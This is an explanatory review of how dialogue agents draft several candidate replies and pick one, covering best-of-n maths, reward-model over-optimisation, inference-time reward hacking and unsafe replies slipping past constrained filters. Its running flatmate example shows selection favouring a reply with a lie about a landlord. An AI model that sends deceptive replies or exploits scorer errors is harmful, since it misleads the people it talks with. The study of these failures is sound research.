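# Choosing among several candidate replies in dialogue agents, and what it does to social outcomes

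## How a dialogue agent drafts several replies and picks one

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The agent can send the first reply the model produces, or it can draft several replies to the same message, score each one and send the one with the highest score. Each draft is called a candidate reply, the model that writes the drafts is the generator, and whatever ranks them is the scorer. The simplest version of this method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts.

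The other party sees only the selected reply, which depends on the scorer as well as the generator. A scorer that predicts sales and one that predicts customer satisfaction can pick different replies from the same batch. Each produces a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the outcome someone wants, and a proxy can leave out things that matter to the other party, such as whether the reply is true. The central question about reply selection is when picking the highest-scoring reply leaves the other party worse off.

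### Why one message has many good replies

Most chat messages, unlike arithmetic questions, have more than one suitable reply. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) calls this the "one-to-many property" and gives the example of two friends deciding what to eat. The man wants burgers, the woman complains about his diet, and he protests that he sometimes has salad. She could naturally say that's untrue, agree to burgers, or accept his point and still tell him to eat better.

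A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An agent can produce this variety by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which gives a different reply on each run, whereas always taking the most probable token will normally give the same reply every time. Small differences grow because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. A reply that happens to open with "Sorry" will probably end up quite different from one that opens with "Sure".

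Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The model computes a raw number z for each token, and the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 the opening word is "Sure" with probability 60%, "Sorry" with 30% and "Nights" with 10%. At T = 0.5 these probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which describes Google's chatbot Meena, reports that low temperatures favour common words, which are safe and unspecific, while high temperatures produce more rare words, such as names, and more mistakes.

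### Four scorers and one batch of drafts

Dana shares a flat with Ravi and lets an agent draft her messages. She has told it she doesn't want to do more cleaning than she does now. Ravi writes that he has started night shifts, can't clean the kitchen on Mondays any more, and would like to change the rota. The agent drafts four replies, and four different scorers rate them. Their scores are invented for illustration.

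| Candidate reply | Dana's own goal (0–10) | Ravi's satisfaction (0–10) | Predicted further messages | A rater's preference (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "Sorry, the landlord wants the rota left as it is, so Mondays have to stay yours." | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Concession: "No problem at all, I'll do the kitchen on Mondays from now on." | 1 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Question: "Night shifts sound tough! How are you sleeping? And what else about the rota bothers you?" | 6 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
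| Swap: "I can take Mondays if you take my Saturday bathroom slot. Shall we start next week?" | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

A different reply scores highest in each column. The refusal contains a lie, since the landlord has asked for nothing. The own-goal scorer has no term for truth, so the lie doesn't lower the refusal's score. A rater who sees only the text can't detect the lie either, and can mark the refusal down only for tone. The concession pleases Ravi most today, but it commits Dana to a job she told the agent she didn't want. If she then skips her Mondays, Ravi would have been better off with the swap. The question keeps the chat going and leaves the rota unchanged.

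One kind of scorer, a reward model, is trained on data to predict a rating, a preference, or a behaviour such as continuing to chat. A developer can instead prompt a general language model to act as judge, without training it for the task. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes such a judge, which compares opening claims and picks the one it finds most convincing. It considers how clear and how moving each claim is, its wording and tone, and whether it urges the listener to act. Those criteria serve the speaker's goal, while the scorer in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) uses criteria that concern the listener: supportiveness, support of the user's autonomy, and the risk of coercion or dependency.

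Both interests can also be present in one system. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents a debt-collection agent. Its employer presumably wants the money, but the judge model that screens the agent's candidate replies rates them on respect and empathy, transparency, and feasibility. The judge scores the whole list twice, once in the original order and once reversed, and the system adds each candidate's two scores. This guards against model judges' known tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the list.

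### The procedures and what they cost

Best-of-n takes a few lines of pseudocode:

```
best_of_n(conversation, n):
    candidates = []
    repeat n times:
        draft = generator.sample(conversation)
        candidates.add(draft)
    for each draft in candidates:
        draft.score = scorer(conversation, draft)
    return the draft with the highest score
```

Computation grows with the number of drafts, n. Generating two drafts takes twice the computation of generating one, as *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out, but the added delay is modest because the hardware can generate both in parallel. A reward model then reads each draft and outputs a single number, which is faster than having a judge write out its reasoning before scoring. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about the overhead in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. They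 note that the working memory for the drafts grows in proportion to their number and length, that parallel drafting still takes longer than writing a single reply, and that a reward model adds to the wait. In a live chat, the agent also can't show the first word of its reply until it has finished and compared the drafts.

Wang and colleagues stop most drafts early to save time and memory. Their method generates all n drafts until no two are identical, continues each for 20 more tokens, and then finishes only the draft whose internal representation is closest to the others. It halved the delay and, with ten or more drafts, cut the extra memory by over 90%. They tested it mainly on mathematics and reasoning, where agreement among drafts is a fair sign of a correct answer. I would be wary of using this rule for social messages, because if three out of four drafts refuse Ravi, their agreement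 is not a very good reason to send him a refusal.

Filtering by threshold removes candidates instead of ranking them. Shen, Qi and colleagues, in *HOKIEBOT*, describe a chatbot for Amazon's 2023 Alexa Prize contest that first dropped offensive, contradictory or repetitive candidates and then ranked the rest. In about a third of test conversations, the basic version of Meena repeated earlier lines towards the end. A simple rule that discarded any candidate with a long overlap with an earlier turn seems to have removed most of this repetition. Such a filter requires one check per candidate, plus a fallback reply in case every candidate fails. An honesty threshold rejects a lie however well the candidate scores elsewhere, whereas a weighted sum lets high scores on other qualities make up for it.

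With lookahead, the agent simulates how the rest of the conversation would go after each candidate reply and scores the likely outcome. In the flatmate case, this could change the ranking based on Dana's own goal. The simulation might show that if her agent refuses, Ravi sleeps through Monday after his shift and Dana ends up cleaning the kitchen. The agent would then have a reason to choose the swap, even though it still serves only Dana. This works only because Ravi's cooperation matters to her. If the other person had no way to affect her outcome, lookahead would strengthen the case for refusing.

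Lookahead takes a lot of computation. With four candidates, five simulated continuations of each, and six messages per continuation, the agent has to generate 120 messages on top of the four drafts, and it has to generate the messages within a continuation one after another. A variant that needs less computation replaces the simulation with a forecast. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) prompts a judge to compare a list of candidate strategies, predict how the conversation would end under each, and score the speaker's goal completion, meaning how far the speaker achieves the aim it was given. In both methods, the accuracy of the score depends on how well the model predicts the other person's reactions.

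Refinement rewrites a draft in response to criticism or a score. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a later Google dialogue model. A user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo show. A second stage sent queries to a search tool, found no support for the claim, and wrote a new reply about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source. The model's output determines how many queries it sends, so the developers set a maximum, four in this example, to prevent an endless loop. Each query must wait for the previous result, which adds delay.

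*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) makes a similar distinction for reasoning models, between running more chains of reasoning in parallel and making each chain longer. Both use more computation, but a longer chain also causes more delay because it has to be written in order. Refinement is slower for the same reason, but it can produce a reply that appears in none of the drafts, though it can also make a draft worse. In the system described in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which imitates human users, one model writes the candidates and a second chooses among them. The second model must return its choice word for word, because rewriting it would pull the text towards the style of an AI assistant.

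Finally, the agent can show its candidates to a person, who picks one, edits one or ignores them all. Drafting takes as much computation as before, and the delay is now the time the person needs to read four messages. Dana would know at once that the landlord had said nothing, but she might not reject the refusal for that reason.

### From "I don't know" to ranked replies

Reply selection in neural chatbots began partly as a way to avoid dull replies. Around 2015, models that chose the most probable reply often produced "I don't know", even to a question as easy as "What is your name?". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that four stock phrases made up 32% of the replies from a model trained on film subtitles. More informative answers were often further down the model's list of candidates, so they reranked the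 list using a second model that estimated the probability of the message given the reply. This estimate is low for "I don't know" because it can follow almost any message. The combined score was (1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply), where λ sets the weight of the second model's estimate. On 1,000 Twitter messages, human judges preferred the reranked replies by a small but statistically significant margin, though they had been instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones, which is close to what the score rewarded. Li and colleagues also noted that an agent that always gives generic answers may come across as uncooperative.

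In 2020, Meena sampled 20 replies at random and sent the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the average of the two measures was about ten percentage points higher with 20 drafts than with one. With 400 drafts, however, the replies made less sense than with 20. In 2022, LaMDA replaced this selection method with one based on predicted ratings. The model that wrote the candidates was also trained to predict how people would rate them. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the predicted probability of that label.

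### The drafts have to differ

If all four replies to Ravi were polite refusals, every scorer in the table would pick a refusal. Li and colleagues found this problem with the film subtitles, where the candidates were so uniformly cautious that reranking had less variety to choose from. The Meena paper shows a similar problem. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model gave ten quite different answers under random sampling, from snorkelling to the smell of the beach. Under beam search, which searches for the most probable sequences, seven of the top ten answers were rewordings of one line about not liking the ocean but loving it, and the other three were versions of "Why don't you like the ocean?".

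Sampling several replies from a modern chat model gives less variety than one might expect. Lee and colleagues had people count how many replies in a set of five differed in meaning. Five separate samples at temperature 0.7 from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave 2.67 distinct replies on average. When each new prompt included the earlier replies and asked for something different, the average rose to 4.66 with no loss of coherence. This took five calls in a row, but a single prompt that asked for all five replies, with an explanation of how each differed from the others, did almost as well, at 4.65. Raising the temperature can also add variety, but it can make replies incoherent. In their example at temperature 2.0, two of three replies from a larger Llama 2 model trailed off into unrelated words. The chatbot in *HOKIEBOT* got variety by collecting candidates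 from several different generators, some of which looked replies up instead of writing them.

Lee and colleagues then added a scorer, a reward model fine-tuned on annotators' choices of which reply they would rather get from a conversation partner. Their most useful comparison is between the scorer's picks and random picks from the same five drafts, because it separates the effect of choosing from the effect of drafting more widely. For the same Llama 2 model, people preferred the scorer's pick in 51% of comparisons and the random pick in 25%, and called the rest a tie. Only five people judged the replies, on 60 conversations, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Many of the winning replies included a question for the other speaker. A scorer trained on raters' preferences may therefore favour some of the same replies as a scorer that predicts a longer chat, even though it wasn't trained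 to predict chat length.

### Selection at reply time and training on selected replies

These procedures don't change the generator, so if the developer switches the scorer off, the agent goes back to sending its first drafts. Training adjusts the internal numbers that determine the generator's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model produce replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In fine-tuning on selected replies, the developer trains the model to imitate the replies that were selected. After either kind of training, the scoring still influences the agent's replies, even if the agent drafts only one per message.

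Selection and training also differ in strength. Selection can only pick from the generator's drafts, so an agent with four drafts will rarely find a reply that the generator produces once in a thousand tries. Training can make that rare reply the usual one. A finding about one method is therefore weak evidence about the other, and published systems often mix them. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, for instance, uses its forecasts as a training reward.

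LaMDA's developers used the same ratings both to rank candidates at reply time and to filter 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue down to 800,000, on which they fine-tuned the model. The share of safe replies rose from 88% to 94.6%, and that of sensible replies from 80.2% to 92.8%. The comparison model already drafted 16 candidates and picked one by its probability and length, so the gains reflect a better scorer and a retrained generator together, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

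### What counts as a social outcome

Sensible, specific and safe describe a single reply, whereas social outcomes concern the people in the conversation and often appear only after it ends. Goal completion measures the outcome for one side only, so Dana's agent completes its goal if she does no extra cleaning, whatever happens to Ravi. Cooperativeness is how far the agent's conduct also serves the other party. Researchers can measure it by whether the two reach an agreement, what the partner gains from it, whether commitments are kept, and how the relationship fares afterwards. An agent can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the concession to Ravi counts as an agreement, but the commitment is broken if Dana stays in bed on a Monday.

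Joint outcome is the sum of the agent's gain and the partner's gain. If the agent acts for someone, as it does for Dana, that person's gain counts as the agent's. Joint outcome can reveal deals that leave both sides worse off than they needed to be, but it doesn't show how the gains are divided. A settlement worth 8 to Dana and nothing to Ravi has the same joint outcome as one worth 4 to each, so any claim about fairness requires looking at the two gains separately. Honesty also needs its own measure, because a successful lie can raise goal completion and, for a while, the partner's satisfaction.

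The measurement also depends on who makes it and when. A simulated partner, an outside rater and the recipient can all judge the same reply differently, and the recipient's own judgment may change within a month. Thoppilan and colleagues conceded that their safety labels could not capture delayed harms, such as a user coming to depend on the system.

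## What probability theory predicts about selection

Best-of-n selection changes which of the generator's replies reach the other party but leaves the generator unchanged. The size of the change depends on the number of drafts and how the scorer ranks them, so one can calculate it without running any conversations. Whether the change hurts the other party depends on how the score relates to that party's interests and on the scorer's mistakes.

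### How best-of-n changes the mix of replies

Suppose Dana's generator writes the concession 40% of the time, the swap 30%, the question 20%, and the refusal, which includes the lie about the landlord, 10%. The agent drafts four replies and sends the one that best serves Dana's goal, ranking the refusal first, then the swap, the question and the concession. It sends the concession only if all four drafts are concessions, which happens about 3% of the time (0.4⁴). It sends either a concession or a question only if every draft is one of those two, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so the question's share is about 10%. The same method gives 53% for the swap and 34% for the refusal. With 16 drafts, Ravi receives the refusal 81% of the time, even though the generator still writes it only 10% of the time.

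The general rule, from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, is

P_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where P_n(y) is the probability that the agent sends reply y, F(y) is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. If the generator has so many possible replies that two drafts never tie, selection multiplies the probability density of each reply by n·F(y)^(n−1), a formula given in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). With 16 drafts, this factor is 16 for the best possible reply and 1/2,048 for a reply in the middle of the ranking. No reply can become more than n times as likely as before, and this also limits how much damage a scorer's mistakes can do.

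Researchers usually summarise the overall change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, they take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability under the generator, and then average over the replies the agent sends. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence for best-of-n follows from the scorer's ranking alone. If drafts never tie, a draft's percentile u in that ranking is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n drafts fall below u with probability u^n, so the winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

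D = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Drafts, n | Divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one fresh draft | Expected maximum of n standard normal draws, m_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

The third column is n/(n + 1), because a fresh draft has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of the set. All the columns show diminishing returns. Going from 4 drafts to 16 raises the expected maximum about as much as going from 16 to 100.

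Earlier papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound when drafts can repeat. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely reply. This bound is tiny for long answers but can be larger in chat, where a reply such as "Sounds good!" could easily make up several per cent of the drafts. With Dana's four possible replies, the true divergence is 0.58 nats for 4 drafts and 1.62 for 16.

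The agent selects a reply at every turn of a conversation, and the divergences add up because the probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, which the logarithm turns into a sum. The other party's messages drop out, because their probability given the conversation so far is the same whether or not the agent selects. Ten turns of best-of-4 therefore give a divergence of up to 6.4 nats, and ten turns of best-of-16 up to 18.4. To reach a divergence of 6.4 nats by drafting complete conversations and picking one, the agent would have to draft about 1,600 of them. With four drafts per turn, some ten-turn conversations can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as without selection.

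### A trade-off between the agent's goal and cooperativeness

Divergence measures how much the replies change, but not who benefits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each candidate reply has a goal value G, for how well it serves the agent's side, and a cooperativeness value C, for how well it serves the other party. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the generator's average draft. The correlation between them, ρ, is negative if drafts that serve the agent's side well tend to serve the other party badly.

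One can split C into a part that moves with G and a part E that doesn't:

C = ρ·G + √(1 − ρ²)·E

If the agent selects on G alone, the winning draft's G averages m_n. Selection doesn't affect E, which still averages zero, so C shifts by ρ·m_n on average. With ρ = −0.3 and 16 drafts, G rises by an average of 1.77 and C falls by an average of 0.53.

If the scorer uses G + a·C, where a is the weight on cooperativeness, G and C each shift by m_n times their correlation with the score. With equal weights, that correlation is √((1 + ρ)/2), or 0.59, for both, so each rises by about 1.04.

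| Score used to pick among 16 drafts (ρ = −0.3) | Change in G | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| G alone | +1.77 | −0.53 |
| G + 0.3·C | +1.68 | 0 |
| G + C | +1.04 | +1.04 |
| C alone | −0.53 | +1.77 |

In the second row, a weight of 0.3 on cooperativeness is enough to stop the other party losing anything, and it reduces the agent's gain by only 0.08. The weight needed is always −ρ, so the agent gives up little to avoid harm when the conflict is mild and more as it gets worse. At ρ = −1, every gain for the agent is an equal loss for the partner, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money, and no choice among the drafts can help both. At ρ = +0.3, selecting on G alone would raise C by 0.53, even though C is not part of the score.

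In this model, selection therefore harms the other party only if the score gives their interests too little weight, given how the two parties' outcomes correlate. That correlation depends on the drafts as well as the situation. In Dana's original batch, her own-goal scores and Ravi's satisfaction have a correlation of −0.78, but the batch also contains the swap, which scores well on both. If the generator produced more replies like the swap, the correlation would be less negative, and selecting only for Dana's goals would harm Ravi less.

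Real scores needn't follow a bell curve, but some evidence suggests the comparison is reasonable. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that choosing replies with a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information about which is best. It also proved that in such a model, selection with divergence D can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of true value among the generator's drafts. For 16 drafts the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, not far above the 1.77 in the table. The same argument with the sign reversed limits how far C can fall. However, the paper's evidence concerns a single value, so it doesn't show how the agent's goal and the partner's interests correlate in real conversations, or rule out that the correlation changes at the top of the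 ranking. For example, friendly replies may serve both sides up to a point, after which the agent can get more for Dana only by lying.

### When the score is partly error

So far the scorer has measured G and C perfectly. Suppose instead that the score S is the true value V plus an independent error X. A draft can then win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the winner is usually a bit of both. If V and X are normal, the expected true value of a reply with score s is

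E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Because of regression to the mean, a draft chosen for its high score will, on average, have a lower true value than the score suggests. If error and true value vary equally, on average only half of a high score is real, so the best of 16 drafts has an average score of 2.50 but an average true value of 1.25. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most. An agent that reports the winning draft's predicted satisfaction as its expected result will therefore be too optimistic, and a fair test has to measure the outcome separately, with something other than the score used to pick the draft.

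Regression to the mean makes selection less useful but not harmful. The true value of the selected reply still rises with each added draft, but more slowly than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) pointed this out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because true value eventually fell in their experiments, a decline that well-behaved independent noise can't explain.

Heavy-tailed scoring errors are one possible reason that stricter selection can fail to produce better replies. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors are uncommon but do occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the effect of keeping only replies that score above a threshold and then raising that threshold. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the average true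 value of the remaining replies keeps growing, provided true value has no upper limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average falls back to that of unselected replies. This happens because an extremely high score can come from either an extremely good reply or an extremely large error, and in the heavy-tailed case the error is by far the more common cause.

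Limiting KL divergence from the generator doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a selection rule can have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a rule occasionally sends a reply whose score is far too high and otherwise behaves like the generator.

They then tested whether scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the distribution looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. These results are moderately reassuring, but they cover two reward models and measure the tail of the score, from which one can only infer the tail of the error.

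The independence assumption matters even more for the other party. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to a reply's true value, the worst long-run result is a reply of average quality. The result can be below average only if the scorer overrates bad replies. The refusal to Ravi is such a reply, because the lie that makes it persuasive also makes it harmful. A preference model that rewards flattery makes the same kind of error.

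### Why more drafts can make the outcome worse

Over-optimisation had already shown up in the Meena chatbot, whose replies made less sense with 400 drafts than with 20. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect systematically. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. Its judgements on about 100,000 pairs of replies served to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then did the selecting. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

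R(d) = d·(α − β·d), where d = √D

Here α reflects how much the small model gets right, and β how quickly its mistakes come to outweigh that. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, while a larger generator over-optimised about as much as a small one.

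They also tested reinforcement learning and found that it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. They concluded that KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare different methods. The gold score, which stood in for the true value, came from another model trained on ratings, so the experiment can't reveal harms that both models overlook.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explained the rise and fall with a bound that holds for any true value between 0 and a maximum R. They describe the scorer by ε, the square root of its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary drafts. They describe the generator by its coverage coefficient, which is low if the generator already writes excellent replies fairly often and high if it rarely does. The shortfall of best-of-n compared with an excellent way of replying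 is then at most a constant times

R · coverage · log(R/ε) / n + ε·√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an excellent reply. The second grows because selection can make a reply up to n times as likely, the limit given at the start of this section. Selection can therefore raise the mean squared error by a factor of up to n, and the typical error by up to √n. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε = 0.05 could have an average error on the replies it picks of up to 0.1 with 4 drafts, 0.2 with 16 and 0.5 with 100. A low average error on ordinary drafts is therefore weak evidence that the scorer is reliable on the drafts it picks.

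Huang and colleagues also proved that this bound is nearly tight. For any large n, there are cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, a scorer with ε = 0.001 would leave a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n reaches the ideal rate under the stricter condition that the excellent way of replying never uses any reply vastly more often than the generator does. These results describe worst cases, and the shortfall may be smaller in many ordinary conversations.

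Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes for the curve of true value against n. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the third case reward hacking and its peak the hacking threshold. They present a theorem that the curve never has more than one turning point, for any bounded true value, but this is too general. Suppose that true value, as a function of the score's percentile u, is 0.28u − 0.5u² + 0.26u³, which rises, dips and rises again. Best-of-n then has a peak at 2 drafts and a trough at 11. The theorem holds for best-of-n if true value changes direction at most once as the score increases. That condition seems plausible for many scorers but needs checking.

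In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and deliberately altered the scores of the top few per cent so that a higher score there meant a lower true value. As predicted, the true value of the reply chosen by best-of-n rose at first and then fell as the number of drafts increased. When the error was confined to the top 5%, a carefully tuned, gentler selection rule achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. Some of these models produced the same rise and fall. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select at all.

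Aouad and colleagues, whose 2026 work gave the limit σ√(2D), also modelled the effect of training data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, D), where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model. Once D exceeds about log M, the reward model has no more information to guide selection, and selecting further risks over-optimisation. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 drafts. The peak gain closely followed √log M. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly with more data. By the √log M formula, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons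 to a trillion.

### Gentler selection rules

An agent can give the score less weight or add a second score, instead of always sending the top-scoring draft. Dana's original batch had own-goal scores of 9 for the refusal, 7 for the swap, 6 for the question and 1 for the concession. For this batch, the main options give the following probabilities.

| Rule | Refusal | Swap | Question | Concession |
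|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n, temperature 2 | 62% | 23% | 14% | 1% |
| Penalised selection, penalty 2 | 54% | 29% | 17% | 0% |
| Random pick from the top two | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-n among drafts with Ravi's satisfaction at 5 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

**Soft best-of-n** picks one of n drafts, each with probability proportional to exp(score/T). A temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random pick. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), as the number of drafts grows, the distribution of chosen drafts approaches the one that best balances average score against KL divergence from the generator. This guarantee applies to the score, so it protects a reply's true value only if the temperature suits the scorer's errors.

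Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for setting how strict selection should be. It makes selection stricter as long as the higher-scoring replies, among those the agent currently sends, are still truly better on average, and stops when the correlation between score and true value reaches zero. It can also choose n for best-of-n. The developer needs a sample of replies with known true values, for instance from a stronger and more expensive judge. Getting those values is the hard part for social outcomes, because the true value may be whether Ravi still trusts Dana next month.

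Huang and colleagues' version of **penalised selection** subtracts a cutoff from every score, discards the drafts that fall below it, and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to its remaining score. In Dana's batch, the cutoff is 4.67, which leaves 4.33 points for the refusal, 2.33 for the swap and 1.33 for the question. A larger penalty lowers the cutoff and spreads the choice more evenly. The rule corresponds to a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare reply becomes common. Once n is large enough, more drafts can't push the shortfall above a fixed limit. With the right penalty, that limit is as low as any method can guarantee, up to a constant. The right penalty depends on the scorer's error and the generator's coverage, and the developer usually knows neither.

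Huang and colleagues tested penalised selection on mathematics and science questions, where a reply's true value is whether its answer is correct. With 8,192 drafts from a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% compared with a single draft, while penalised selection raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and penalised selection by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured penalised selection, because the researchers tuned its penalty but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

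**Quantilisation** picks at random from the top fraction q of the generator's replies. No reply can then become more than 1/q times as likely, so the selected replies do at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the generator's ordinary replies. This holds even if nobody has defined the harm or can measure it, but the limit offers little protection if the ordinary replies are already harmful. A practical version draws n replies and picks at random from the best k, which gives a limit of n/k. Picking from the top 4 of 16 has the same limit of 4 as best-of-4, but if the score is accurate and normally distributed, it gains 1.20 standard deviations instead of 1.03. It also requires four times as many drafts. The threshold result of Kwa and colleagues is a reason not to make q very small, since with heavy-tailed errors the average benefit eventually disappears.

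All three rules use only Dana's goal, so none of them can identify the refusal as a problem. They send it less often because they rely less on the score, which also makes them give up some good replies. **A constraint on a second score** adds information that the three rules lack. If the agent must first reject any draft that would leave Ravi below 5 out of 10, it sends the swap every time. When the second score is accurate, every draft that passes meets the minimum, however many the agent writes.

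Selection can favor replies that the second score gets wrong. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies filters that occasionally let an unsafe reply through. If the wrongly admitted replies have a heavier upper tail on the first score than the safe ones, the probability of sending an unsafe reply approaches 1 as n grows, even if the filter rarely errs. In the paper's simulation, 39% of drafts were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the remaining 60%. The unsafe share of sent replies rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. A chi-squared penalty limits this growth but can't remove unsafe replies the filter has already admitted.

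The result depends heavily on which reward model ranks the drafts that pass the filter. Wachi and colleagues tested real language models on requests for harmful content. With one reward model, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. When they used another reward model with the same drafts and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. A developer who adds a check on honesty or fairness therefore has to test it together with the reward model, at the number of drafts the agent will use.

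### What the formulas leave out

All these results treat the value of a reply as fixed once the agent has written it. In a conversation, the value also depends on what the other person does next. Suppose the refusal is worth 9 to Dana today and the swap 7, but Ravi's help next month is worth another 4 to her, and he will give it only if she agrees to the swap. The swap is then worth 11 to her in total and the refusal 9, but an agent that picks the best reply for the current turn sends the refusal. More drafts make this error more frequent, even if the scorer scores today's value perfectly. The other person may also learn from experience or walk away, as partners do in some bargaining games.

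Scoring whole conversations would fix the short-sightedness in principle, and the formulas still apply if the agent draws complete conversations independently and picks one. The agent can't do this with a live partner, because it controls only its own messages. Lookahead replaces the partner with a simulated one, so any systematic difference between the two becomes an error in the score, and selection favours the replies that work best on the simulation. Wachi and colleagues exclude methods that search step by step or revise drafts in response to scores, and suspect that these could exploit a scorer's mistakes more strongly than independent drafts do.

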